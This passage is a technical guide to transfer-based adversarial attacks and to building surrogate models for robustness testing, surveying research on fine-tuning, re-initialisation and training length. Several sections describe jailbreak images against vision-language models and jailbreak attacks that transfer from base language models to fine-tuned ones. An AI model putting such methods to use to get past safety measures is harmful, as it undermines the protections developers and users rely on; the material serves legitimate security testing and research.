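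Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, work out the difference mathematically. Developers call the pretrained part of a network, without its head, the backbone. Suppose the backbone has *m* blocks, and let *J*ᵢ be the derivative of block *i*'s output with respect to its input. The gradient that an attack needs contains the product of all these derivatives. If the target's makers trained only a new head, the product is the same in the public backbone and in the target, and the gradients differ only because of the head. Full fine-tuning changes each *J*ᵢ to *J*ᵢ + *H*ᵢ, so the mismatch includes the term

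$$\prod_{i=1}^{m}(J_i+H_i)-\prod_{i=1}^{m}J_i$$

Small changes in many blocks can thus add up to a large change in the gradient.

Lu and colleagues tested this on systems that find and label actions in video. They computed attacks on VideoMAE, a public video model, with a budget of 8/255. Three of the target systems used VideoMAE with its weights frozen, and a fourth, AdaTAD, had fine-tuned it. A standard attack, iterated FGSM with momentum, lowered the frozen systems' scores from about 50 out of 100 to about 7, and AdaTAD's from 53 to 19. Adding the researchers' own attack to the standard one left the frozen systems below 0.5 and AdaTAD only slightly higher, at 4.07. AdaTAD also differs from the others in design, so fine-tuning may not account for the whole gap.

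### What else the attacker needs to know

Chin and colleagues' attacker had only the checkpoint. Arakelyan and colleagues asked how much further knowledge would help such an attacker. They took 21 public backbones, all pretrained without labels, and trained 352 classifiers from them on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, pets and flowers. They trained the whole network for some classifiers and only the added layers (one or three) for others. They then attacked each classifier using others built on the same backbone as surrogates, which gave about 20,000 comparisons.

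In each comparison, the source could differ from the target in tuning mode (whole network or added layers only), dataset or depth of the head. The researchers measured how far the transferred attack fell short of a white-box attack on the target. A wrong guess about the tuning mode widened this gap most, followed by a wrong guess about the dataset and then about the depth of the head.

Transferred attacks came close to white-box success when the target's makers had trained only the added layers. When they had trained the whole network, the attacks were much weaker, and knowing more about the training hardly helped the attacker. Attacks were also less effective on pets and flowers than on the two CIFAR datasets. Every source shared its target's backbone, so these results show which details are most useful to an attacker who already has the checkpoint, but not how much the checkpoint itself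 helps.

Arakelyan and colleagues also designed a backbone attack, which needs no surrogate classifier at all. The attacker uses only the public backbone *B* and the image *x*:

1. Run *x* through the backbone and store the resulting list of features, *B*(*x*).
2. Add a small random change to the image, within the budget.
3. Run the changed image *x′* through the backbone and compute the loss 1 − cos(*B*(*x*), *B*(*x′*)). The cosine is 1 when the two lists of features point in the same direction, so the loss grows as they turn apart.
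4. Take one PGD step to raise this loss, then repeat from step 3.

The attack requires the random change in step 2 because the loss is at its minimum when the two images are identical, so the gradient there is zero and gives no direction. The attack uses no labels, no head and no information about the victim's task.

The backbone attack works particularly well when the victim's backbone is frozen, because the victim's head then receives exactly the distorted features that the attacker computed. In the experiments, it beat almost all the attacks from surrogates with partial knowledge and often came close to white-box success. An attack computed on a full surrogate has to fool that surrogate's head, which may tie it to details that the victim doesn't share.

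A further experiment compared attacks using the backbone weights alone with attacks using "everything but the weights". The researchers trained two matching sets of classifiers from one ResNet-50 backbone, changing only the batch size (the number of images the network processes before each update). On average, attacks from a classifier's exact counterpart in the other set did no better than the backbone attack. But the counterparts had started from the same backbone too, so the attacker lacked only the finished weights. The experiment therefore shows that the rest of the recipe adds little for an attacker who already has the checkpoint, but it doesn't measure how useful the recipe would be without the checkpoint.

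The paper's claim that these attacks beat strong black-box methods warrants more caution, because the comparison allowed Square Attack, the black-box baseline, only 10 queries per image. Square Attack searches for an adversarial example by sending altered images to the target. Methods of this kind need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries by the paper's own account, so a fair comparison would allow far more.

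### Foundation models

Later work extends the finding to foundation models, large pretrained models that developers adapt to many tasks. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked vision transformers and CLIP, which matches images with text. Their attack transferred to classification, captioning, retrieval, segmentation and depth estimation. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) similarly reports that adversarial patches computed on a base model for controlling robots also disrupted models fine-tuned from it.

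Lu and colleagues computed their attack on the public image encoder SigLIP and tested it on chatbots that answer questions about videos. It reversed 76.06% of LLaVA-NeXT's correct answers about actions, and LLaVA-NeXT uses SigLIP. At twice the budget, it reversed 48.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% for GPT-5 mini, commercial models whose encoders are not public. The chatbots differ in many other ways, so the gap only suggests that a shared encoder helps the attack transfer, but the attack can clearly work when the target's encoder is unknown.

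*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks on a language model usually transfer better from the pretrained model it was built on than from unrelated models.

### Surrogates that keep the victim's backbone

A tester who needs a surrogate quickly may take the victim's backbone, attach a new head and train only the head. The surrogate then shares almost all of its weights with the victim. In a ResNet-18 for 120 dog breeds, the head holds only about 0.5% of the weights, so the other 99.5% would be identical in both models. The surrogate may still look like a separate model because it has its own labels and training images.

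A test with a surrogate that shares the victim's backbone measures a grey-box attack, in which the attacker knows the backbone and lacks only the head. This is true even if the surrogate has a different label list or a deeper head. The test is fair for an outsider who has identified the backbone, provided the victim's developers used a public one unchanged. If they fine-tuned it, a surrogate built on their version contains weights that no outsider has.

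Training the whole surrogate from the public checkpoint is better, but how much independence this adds depends on the task. Chin and colleagues' results range from 7 to 72 points, so the tester can't assume that full fine-tuning has been enough.

If the attacker is an outsider with the checkpoint, the tester should also run the backbone attack directly on the public weights. This requires no surrogate training, and when the victim's backbone is frozen, it may estimate the true risk more accurately than any surrogate the tester could build.

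## Building a surrogate by intermediate fine-tuning

A surrogate fine-tuned directly from the victim's public checkpoint may stay very close to the victim. Intermediate fine-tuning adds a training phase intended to make the two models differ more. The tester first trains the checkpoint on another dataset and then on the victim's task, so the surrogate starts that task from different weights than the victim did. This takes far less compute than pretraining a new model, but the surrogate still descends from the shared checkpoint.

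### Where the method comes from

Researchers first used the extra phase to make language models more accurate. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, took pretrained models such as BERT and GPT, trained them on an intermediate task with plenty of labelled examples, and then fine-tuned them on the target task. They updated all the weights in both phases, gave each task its own new output layer, restarted the optimiser between phases and stopped each phase after at most three passes through the data. Intermediate training on MNLI, which involves predicting whether one sentence follows from another, raised BERT's score on a similar task with only 2,500 training examples from 70.0 to 83.4.

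A tester needs the extra phase to make a lasting difference to the model, whether or not it improves accuracy. *Model Ratatouille* (Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence that the difference lasts. Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned copies of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to recognise everyday objects, after first training some of the copies on DomainNet, a larger collection of photographs and drawings. Two models' mistakes overlapped less when only one had trained on DomainNet than when both or neither had, and this difference lasted through all 5,000 steps of training on the final task. It was smaller on images like those in the training set, which are the kind most transfer tests use. Ramé and colleagues counted ordinary mistakes and ran no attacks, so their results don't show how far the transfer rate would fall.

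### The procedure

Suppose the makers of the road-sign classifier fine-tuned it from a public ImageNet checkpoint. The tester would build the surrogate as follows:

1. Start from the public checkpoint, not from the victim's finished weights.
2. Replace the head with a randomly initialised one for the intermediate task, and leave every layer free to change.
3. Train on the intermediate dataset until accuracy on held-out images stops rising.
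4. Discard the intermediate head, attach a new random one for road signs, and restart the optimiser.
5. Train all the weights on road signs with a new random seed and a new data order, using only the images, labels and settings that the threat model allows.
6. Measure accuracy on unaltered test images. If it falls well short of the victim's, change the intermediate phase and start again from the checkpoint.

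The tester should finish step 6 before running any attack, so that attack results play no part in choosing the surrogate.

Step 4 differs from Ramé and colleagues' recipe. They gave every model the same starting head so that the models' weights would stay compatible for averaging. A surrogate doesn't need compatible weights, and a shared head would only make it more like the victim.

It is also worth training a second surrogate the same way but skipping steps 2 and 3. Without this comparison, the tester can't tell what the intermediate phase changed.

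### Choosing the intermediate data

If the intermediate data resemble the pretraining data, fine-tuning tends to change the network's features only slightly. Very different data cause a larger change but may damage features that the final task needs. The table shows how Phang and colleagues' choice of intermediate task affected the average score on nine language tasks.

| Intermediate task | BERT | GPT |
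|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 75.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 82.4 | 76.7 |
| The same question about image captions (SNLI) | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 80.9 | 76.0 |
| Has someone swapped words in this sentence? | 77.4 | 76.6 |

Training on the word-swapping task lowered BERT's score by 3.4 points, although the task's sentences came from books BERT had already seen in pretraining. Unfamiliar text therefore can't explain the drop, and the task itself was probably the cause. The same task improved GPT's score, so it is hard to predict which intermediate tasks will do harm. BERT's drop was larger when the final tasks had little data. With at most 1,000 training examples per task, its average fell from 74.2 to 63.9.

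Image classifiers show a similar pattern. Ramé and colleagues tested models on kinds of images excluded from training. Intermediate fine-tuning raised accuracy from 85.9% to 89.0% on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings and sketches, but lowered it from 50.4% to 46.7% on photographs of wild animals. They attribute the drop to the intermediate datasets, none of which resembled wildlife photographs.

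Even a distant dataset may not take the surrogate as far from the victim as the tester hopes. Ramé and colleagues checked whether two fine-tuned models, with weights θ*ₐ* and θ*_b*, lay in the same "valley" of the loss, a connected region of weights that all work well. They mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions λ and asked whether accuracy held up:

$$\mathrm{acc}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_a+\lambda\theta_b\big) \gtrsim (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{acc}(\theta_a)+\lambda\,\mathrm{acc}(\theta_b)$$

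Two unrelated networks would normally fail this test, because a blend of their weights classifies poorly. Models with different intermediate training usually passed. They failed when the intermediate data were microscope images of cells and the final task was to classify either wildlife or tissue slides, but passed when the final task after the same microscope images was to classify everyday objects. Ramé and colleagues infer that models pass as long as either the intermediate task or the final one is similar enough to pretraining.

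If this is right, the victim's task limits what intermediate fine-tuning can do. Road-sign photographs look fairly similar to ImageNet photographs, so a road-sign surrogate might end up in the victim's valley no matter what intermediate data it was trained on. The method can do more when the victim's task is unusual, as with medical scans.

A large labelled dataset of a clearly different kind, such as satellite images, is a reasonable choice if the victim's makers did not use it. Its effect on accuracy is uncertain, so the tester should try two or three datasets and report all of them.

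### Steps, learning rate and free layers

The number of training steps and the learning rate together limit how far the weights can move. In plain gradient descent, each step changes the weights by the learning rate η*ₜ* times the gradient *g*ₜ, so after *T* steps

$$\|\theta_T-\theta_0\| \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\,\|g_t\|$$

Doubling the learning rate or the number of steps can therefore double the maximum distance, if the gradients stay the same size. The actual distance is smaller because many steps partly cancel each other. The gradients also tend to shrink as the model learns the intermediate task, so further steps at a low learning rate may add little distance.

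A higher learning rate can push the model out of the valley where it started, but too high a rate ruins its accuracy. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *LGV*, continued training an ImageNet ResNet-50 on the same data at a constant rate of 0.05, half the initial rate of its original training. The training loss jumped from 0.95 to 3.1 in the first few passes, which they took as a sign that the model had left its valley. Accuracy fell by about 5 points at this rate. It was 67% at a rate of 0.1 and 33% at a rate of 1. Suitable rates differ greatly between networks (Phang and colleagues used 0.00002 for BERT), so these values are only a starting point for a similar ResNet.

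Frozen layers stay identical to the checkpoint, but training every layer doesn't guarantee a large change either. Tan and colleagues compared language models fine-tuned the ordinary way with versions fine-tuned by LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For eight base models, attacks prepared with the base succeeded 0 to 4 percentage points more often on the LoRA versions. With 100 test prompts per model, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Varying the learning rate and the number of fine-tuning passes also made little difference.

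Adding a later phase of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, lowered the success rate of inherited attacks by 5 to 13 points. Most of the attacks still worked.

### How transfer fades between close relatives

The best graded evidence on how further training affects transfer comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 of them in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Most consisted of a pretrained image encoder, a pretrained language model and a small connector between the two. The researchers used images that made a model give harmful answers, and another model scored how harmful and useful the answers were.

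The adversarial images always worked on the model they were computed on, but had little or no effect on almost all the others, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. Computing one image against eight models at once didn't help. Sharing one large pretrained component was therefore not enough for these attacks to transfer, in contrast to the results for image classifiers.

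Schaeffer and colleagues then tried much more closely related models, whose encoder, language model and connector had all started from identical weights. The table gives approximate scores.

| How the target differed from the attacked model | Target's score without the attack | Target's score with the transferred attack | Attacked model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training data | 15% | 40–60% | 87.5% |
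| Three passes through the same data instead of one | 30% | 40% | 87.5% |
| Two training stages instead of one | – | No transfer | – |

With extra training data, the transferred images produced between a third and three-fifths of the rise seen on the attacked model. After two more passes through the same data, they produced about a sixth. Transfer was stronger to checkpoints saved after 1.25 and 1.5 passes, so it weakened gradually as training continued.

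The result for two-stage training is the most relevant to intermediate fine-tuning. In two-stage training, the developer first trains only the connector, then trains the connector and the language model together. One-stage training skips the first stage. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the extra stage effectively gives the connector a different starting point, which is also what intermediate fine-tuning is meant to do for a whole network. In this case, the extra stage removed transfer completely. But the connector had started from random weights, whereas a pretrained backbone already has useful features and its weights may not change as much.

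The researchers also computed adversarial images against several relatives at once and tested them on a held-out relative. Transfer improved as the number of attacked models rose from one to two to eight. With eight, the score on the target came close to the maximum in every case except the two-stage model, which remained unaffected.

Anyone who has the checkpoint can fine-tune several models related to the victim with little compute, so a test with just one surrogate could understate the danger from such an attacker. The tester should also compute attacks against several surrogates together.

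### Whether later work agrees

Later studies suggest that the failures to transfer depended partly on the type of attack. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes from the input. If a network computes *w*·φ(*x*), where φ(*x*) is the representation of input *x* and *w* holds the final weights, a second network can compute the same answers with its representations rotated by a matrix *Q*. Any change to the input changes both outputs equally. But if an attacker adds the same δ to both representations, the first network's output changes by *w*·δ and the second's by *w*·(*Q*⁻¹δ).

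These two changes agree only if the representations line up in the right way. For a random rotation in *H* dimensions, the average size of the effect that carries over, as a fraction of the original effect, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 1,000 dimensions this is 2.5%, and the effect is as likely to be in the wrong direction as in the right one.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a vision-language model much like a change to its internal representations, because each model's connector translates images differently. Consistent with this, text attacks transferred between the same kinds of model, although success on individual targets ranged from 0% to 100%.

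Their experiment on fine-tuned language models suggests that a short intermediate phase may leave a surrogate too similar to the original model. They trained one Llama model with 3 billion parameters on three different datasets and saved it every 200 steps up to 800, which gave 13 versions including the original. Attacks on internal representations transferred consistently between these versions, and many worked as well on other versions as on the one they were computed on. Such attacks mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models. Fine-tuning on a different dataset for up to 800 steps therefore did little to prevent transfer.

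Work on other attacks also qualifies the 2024 result. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attack images made without constraints overfit to the surrogate and fail on other models, while constrained images transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues had warned that a different attack might change their findings. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025) confirms that images computed on a base model often fail once that model has been fully fine-tuned, but shows that an attacker with only the base model can still exploit weaknesses that survive fine-tuning.

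Fine-tuned language models inherit weaknesses too. Tan and colleagues tested five fine-tuned versions of each of eight base models. A standard attack computed on the base model succeeded against the fine-tuned versions on 9.4% to 39.6% of prompts, depending on the base. That was between about a third and just over half of its success rate with full (white-box) access. An attack designed to exploit inherited weaknesses succeeded on 62.6% to 89.0% of prompts, more than the standard attack achieved with full access. A low transfer rate from one standard attack is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned model no longer shares its base's weaknesses.

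### Why the transfer rate does not measure distance alone

Fine-tuning can also change how well attacks made on a surrogate transfer, and Li and colleagues list it among the ways to improve transfer. The clearest example is LGV, the method behind the high-learning-rate experiment on ResNet-50. It saves the weights four times in each of ten more passes through the training data, then computes each step of an attack on a different one of the 40 saved models. Gubri and colleagues tested the resulting attacks on separately trained classifiers, with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

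| Source of the attack | Source's accuracy | Success on another ResNet-50 | Success on VGG-19 | Success on Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 45.3% | 16.6% | 5.3% |
| 50 copies with random noise added to the weights | 76.2% | 60.6% | 22.7% | 6.6% |
| One model with the average of the 40 saved weights | 72.2% | 84.9% | 42.4% | 12.2% |
| All 40 saved models in turn | 70.8% | 95.4% | 67.8% | 25.3% |

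Attack success on the other ResNet-50 more than doubled, although the source had become less accurate and the target had not changed. The two models did not share starting weights, so inherited weights can't explain the increase. The gain came from combining the saved fine-tuned models, which were generally worse sources than the original when used individually.

Gubri and colleagues suggest that the combined models have a flatter loss, one that changes less sharply as the weights or the image change. Two models' losses rarely peak at exactly the same image, but an attack that reaches a broad peak on the source is more likely to work on the target if the target's peak is nearby.

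Ordinary training choices can have a similar effect. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 50 and 100. For each of ten targets, attacks transferred best when the source came from epochs 51 to 55, just after the first cut. Transfer then declined, but peaked again after the second cut. When they moved the cut, the peak moved with it, and with a constant learning rate there was no peak. Two surrogates trained on the same intermediate data could therefore give different transfer rates just because the tester stopped training at different points in the schedule.

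If the attack is crafted on the victim and tested on the surrogate, the transfer rate depends on how easily the surrogate is fooled. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found that fine-tuning often made Llama-2 models more sensitive to adversarial inputs. *Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko et al., 2025) links such changes to the characteristics of the fine-tuning data. An intermediate dataset could therefore raise the transfer rate by making the surrogate easier to fool, even if it also makes the surrogate less similar to the victim.

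A third model, unrelated to the victim or the checkpoint, helps separate these effects. Suppose attacks from a directly fine-tuned surrogate fool the victim 80% of the time and the unrelated model 30% of the time. If adding an intermediate phase lowers the victim's rate to 60% but leaves the unrelated model's at 30%, the likely reason is that the surrogate is now further from the victim. If both rates fall by 20 points, the surrogate has probably just become a weaker source of attacks.

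The tester should also give both surrogates the same final schedule and save each one at the same point. Averaging the weights of one surrogate but not the other would spoil the comparison.

### When intermediate fine-tuning is enough

Intermediate fine-tuning is a fair method when the other party would have the base checkpoint, because the shared base is then part of the threat. It is especially suitable when the victim's weights are public and the tester wants to know whether attacks computed on them would work on other companies' models from the same family. Those companies will have trained the checkpoint on their own data, and surrogates fine-tuned on different intermediate datasets imitate that variety.

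When testing against an attacker who wants to fool one particular victim, the tester shouldn't rely only on surrogates of this kind. The attacker has no reason to move away from a checkpoint that makes attacks easier, so the tester should also include a directly fine-tuned surrogate and the backbone attack. Otherwise the intermediate fine-tuning may make the victim look safer than it is.

Intermediate fine-tuning isn't enough when the attacker could not identify the checkpoint, or when the tester wants to make a claim about unrelated systems. Fine-tuning for more steps or on more distant data may reduce what the surrogate inherits from the checkpoint, but it doesn't guarantee independence and can lower accuracy. In these cases, the tester has to replace the inherited weights or start from a model that never had them.

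## Building a surrogate by random re-initialisation

Random re-initialisation replaces trained weights with random values, so the surrogate must relearn that part of the network. The term covers three procedures, which remove very different amounts of what a surrogate inherits.

| What gets new random weights | Cost | What the surrogate still shares with the victim |
|---|---|---|
| The head only | Very low if the rest stays frozen | The whole backbone, if the victim's makers froze theirs too |
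| The head and some top layers | About the same as ordinary fine-tuning | The architecture, the pretraining data and the lower layers' starting weights |
| Every layer | A full training run on the task data | The architecture, plus the task images, labels and recipe if the tester reuses them |

### A new head

The tester loads the public checkpoint, attaches a randomly initialised head for the victim's task, freezes every other layer and trains the head. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) say this takes as much computation as training a one-layer network. Ordinary fine-tuning already includes a new head, so resetting it adds no distance beyond that of ordinary fine-tuning.

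Random re-initialisation also leaves attackers nearly everything they need. The attack in *Headless Horseman* (2020) uses only the victim's backbone and no information about its labels, yet it lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by over 40%. A surrogate built this way is therefore suitable only for a grey-box test.

### New top layers over old lower layers

A partial reset goes further down the network:

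1. Load the public checkpoint and choose how many top blocks to replace.
2. Draw new weights for those blocks and the head from the distribution that the architecture's designers used. For BERT this is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02.
3. Train the whole network on the task, with no layer frozen.
4. Repeat with different numbers of blocks, and choose between them by accuracy on held-out images or text before running any attack.

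In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) used random re-initialisation to make BERT more accurate on small datasets. They reset between one and six of its 24 blocks and trained each version with 20 random seeds. After three epochs (passes through the training data), the reset models had higher average scores on every dataset than models with no blocks reset. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the average rose from 69.5 to 72.6. Resetting more blocks eventually stopped helping and sometimes lowered accuracy.

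A partial reset therefore need not make the surrogate a worse classifier. But even with six new blocks, three quarters of BERT's blocks start from the same weights as the victim's. Resetting a single layer probably makes the surrogate differ even less from the victim. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reset each of the 12 layers of a smaller BERT in turn and found little effect on accuracy after fine-tuning, with one exception. One explanation it offers is that the layers on either side constrain what the new layer can learn. If so, the new layer may end up doing much the same job as the old one.

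The layers that a partial reset replaces are also the ones that fine-tuning changes most. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) trained ResNet-50 classifiers on chest X-rays, starting some from ImageNet weights and others from random ones. They compared pairs of trained models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two models represent the same inputs.

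| Pair of models | First layer | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (top) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from ImageNet weights | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| One from ImageNet, one random | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.08 |
| Both random | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

The two pretrained models were already quite different at the top (similarity 0.16) but very similar near the bottom (0.82), so resetting stage 4 would replace the part where they had least in common. Neyshabur and colleagues also found that lower layers hold more general features and higher layers more specialised ones.

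Wang and colleagues explain why an attacker can exploit the lower layers without knowing anything about the rest. Suppose the victim keeps the first *K* layers of a public checkpoint frozen. Write *T*ₖ(*x*) for the output of those layers and *h* for everything above them, so that the victim computes *h*(*T*ₖ(*x*)). If the attacker can alter an image *x* into *x′* so that its output at layer *K* matches that of some other image *z*, then

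$$T_K(x')=T_K(z)\;\Rightarrow\; h(T_K(x'))=h(T_K(z))$$

for every possible *h*. The victim must give *x′* the same label as *z*, however its makers trained the upper layers. An exact match is seldom possible with a small change to the image, so the attack minimises the distance between the two outputs within a budget.

If the victim's makers trained the lower layers too, *T*ₖ changes and the match becomes approximate, but attacks on the checkpoint's features can still work. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) computed attacks on public vision transformers and tested them on fine-tuned versions, with a perturbation budget of 10/255. The average success rate was above 90% across ten datasets and three fine-tuning methods.

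However, later layers were sometimes the most vulnerable. Zheng and colleagues attacked different layers of three 12-layer transformers and measured how far each attack turned the features away from their original direction. For a model pretrained with MAE, which learns to fill in hidden parts of images, attacks on layers 1 to 3 worked best. For DINO, which learns to match different views of an image, the most vulnerable layers were 7 to 9. For AugReg, which uses labelled images, they were 11 and 12. Resetting the top two layers might therefore remove much of the shared weakness from an AugReg surrogate but very little from an MAE one. The researchers did not reset any layers, so a tester would have to check this.

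Resetting many blocks can also change the blocks below them. When Zhang and colleagues reset ten of BERT's blocks, the bottom blocks moved further from their pretrained values during training. A tester who wants a surrogate that differs more from the checkpoint could try this, as long as the model remains accurate.

### New weights throughout

For a full reset, the tester keeps only the architecture, sets every layer's weights to random values and trains on the task from the beginning. The surrogate then shares no weights with the checkpoint.

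Neyshabur and colleagues used the same kind of blending test as Ramé and colleagues to check whether such models end up in the same region of weight space. Accuracy stayed high across all blends of two models that started from the same ImageNet weights. Two models that started from random weights had a clear barrier between them, a range of blends that performed much worse than either model. The barrier appeared even when both models started from identical random values, so the differences that arose during training were enough to separate them.

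The distances between the finished weights mostly followed the same pattern. On clip art, two models that started from ImageNet weights ended 178 units apart, while two that started from random weights ended 822 units apart. On chest X-rays, the corresponding distances were much closer to each other, at 200 and 255.

Attacks can transfer well even between models in separate regions of weight space. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, trained ResNet-18 classifiers separately on CIFAR-10 and used one to attack another. With a perturbation budget of about 13/255, a 20-step version of FGSM cut the target's accuracy from 94.8% to 22.4%. Sharing an architecture and training images was evidently enough for the attack to transfer.

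A full reset can also produce a poor classifier. Wang and colleagues trained a face recogniser for 65 people with ten photographs of each. It was 93.47% accurate when it started from a pretrained face model and close to random guessing when it started from random weights. With more data, longer training can help. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* cites earlier work in which randomly initialised image classifiers closed much or all of the gap to ImageNet-pretrained ones after longer training.

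Even an accurate surrogate may understate the danger if the victim was pretrained and the surrogate was not, as the eye-photograph results of Bortsova and colleagues suggest. If the victim's makers started from random weights, a natural choice is to reset all the surrogate's weights and train it on the task data alone. Otherwise, the tester should consider pretraining the surrogate too.

### How much depends on the random start

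A full reset leaves the result partly to chance. Katzir and Elovici showed this in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* with two surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights. The surrogates and the 100 targets were all VGG-19 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 photographs, the researchers computed 100 adversarial examples on each surrogate with identical attack settings, and tried each example on every target. They then counted how often matching examples from the two surrogates either both fooled a given target or both failed.

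The agreement of about 80% (82% for targeted attacks) could arise simply because most attacks fail. Two unrelated surrogates that each succeeded on a random 10% of attempts would agree 82% of the time (0.1² + 0.9²). When Katzir and Elovici left out the examples that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27% for untargeted attacks and 14% for targeted ones.

A test with one surrogate doesn't reliably show which inputs are vulnerable. The overall transfer rate is probably steadier, because disagreements between surrogates can cancel. Suppose two surrogates agree on 80% of 1,000 attacks and disagree on the other 200. Their transfer rates are identical if each surrogate alone succeeds on 100 of those 200, but differ by 10 percentage points if the split is 150 and 50. The tester can't know how far apart the rates are without training a second surrogate, and preferably several, with error bars over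 the seeds.

Katzir and Elovici also asked whether an attacker could predict that a particular example would work. In an experiment with handwritten digits, attacks succeeded only 8% of the time on average, even though the attacker knew everything about the targets except their weights. Very few digits gave examples that fooled at least 80 of the 100 targets. In the corresponding CIFAR-10 experiment, the average was 36%, and examples made from the same photograph often fooled different sets of targets.

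Success depended heavily on the starting image. For the digits, the standard deviation of the success rate was 0.02 among examples made from one image and 0.18 across all examples. A tester with limited compute should therefore attack many images once each, because repeated attacks on a few images add less information.

The researchers conclude that transfer is a much smaller threat than people believe, at least from attackers who cannot risk failing. Someone trying to pass an airport's face-recognition system, for example, would not accept a 20% chance of detection. This argument is reasonable for that attacker, but it does not apply to a service that anyone can try to fool thousands of times. The conclusion also rests on an attack called HopSkipJump, which produces images very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, the line at which its label changes. A slightly different boundary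 in the target could easily make such an attack fail. Attacks that use the whole budget to maximise the loss may be more predictable.

### Training length as a hidden variable

A fully reset surrogate needs more training than a fine-tuned one, and a tester with limited compute may stop training early. Stopping early can change the transfer rate as much as the reset does, often in the opposite direction from what one would expect.

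Miller and Vosoughi call a model undertrained if it was saved before validation loss (loss on held-out data) reached its lowest point. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs and computed attacks on versions saved during training. The table compares the best undertrained version with the fully trained one, using the same 20-step attack as before. Lower accuracy means more transfer.

| Target | Target's accuracy with no attack | After attack from fully trained source | After attack from undertrained source |
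|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.8% | 22.4% | 2.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 94.1% | 22.4% | 2.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 94.9% | 35.4% | 5.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.6% | 21.6% | 2.1% |

The source had the same architecture, data and starting weights in both attack columns, and stopping its training at a different epoch was enough to lower the targets' accuracy by another 20 to 30 points. The best epochs for attacking another ResNet-18 were roughly between 20 and 40, well before the end of training. Miller and Vosoughi picked the best epoch in hindsight, but for most attacks the same epoch was best for every target, so an attacker could find it using other models.

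The benefit of early stopping was usually smaller on ImageNet, and almost zero when MobileNetV2 was the source model. It also disappeared when both models were adversarially trained and resisted multi-step attacks.

Gubri and colleagues chose the stopping point using separate images and target models to avoid hindsight bias. Early stopping still helped, but less. The table shows the average success rate of attacks from a ResNet-50 source against ten targets, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. It includes a source trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which updates the weights differently.

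| How the source was trained | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Training cost relative to normal (CIFAR-10 / ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally, to the end | 56.1% | 17.8% | 1 / 1 |
| Normally, stopped early | 70.2% | 20.0% | 0.36 / 0.77 |
| With SAM, to the end | 85.5% | 48.8% | 2 / 2 |

SAM looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. At each step it moves the weights *w* a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss *L* fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights:

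$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\alpha\,\nabla L\!\left(w_t+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w_t)}{\|\nabla L(w_t)\|}\right)$$

Attacks transferred best with ρ set to 0.3, six times the original value. On ImageNet, this lowered a ResNet-18's ordinary accuracy by about 2 points but made it a much better source of attacks.

### Why longer training can weaken attacks

A common explanation is that networks first learn robust features, which small changes to an image do not disturb, and later learn brittle ones that transfer less well. Gubri and colleagues tested this with surrogates trained on versions of CIFAR-10 containing mostly robust or mostly brittle features. If the explanation were right, attacks from the brittle-feature surrogate should have improved as training went on. Instead, attacks from both surrogates peaked at about the same epochs and then declined.

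They favour an explanation based on the shape of the loss. Just after the learning rate drops, the model settles into a fairly flat region. Further training moves it into a narrow minimum, where its features are too specific to that model. Miller and Vosoughi's measurements fit this account. The loss curved less sharply around each image at the best epochs than at the end of training. Transfer was also stronger when the source's gradients were more similar to the target's. Curvature, gradient similarity and the source's architecture together accounted for about 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy under attack.

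In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) use the gap between training and validation accuracy as a sign that a model has become too specific. Their attack saves checkpoints throughout one training run, discards those that are still poor classifiers, and prefers those with small gaps. It then averages the gradients from the chosen checkpoints at each step.

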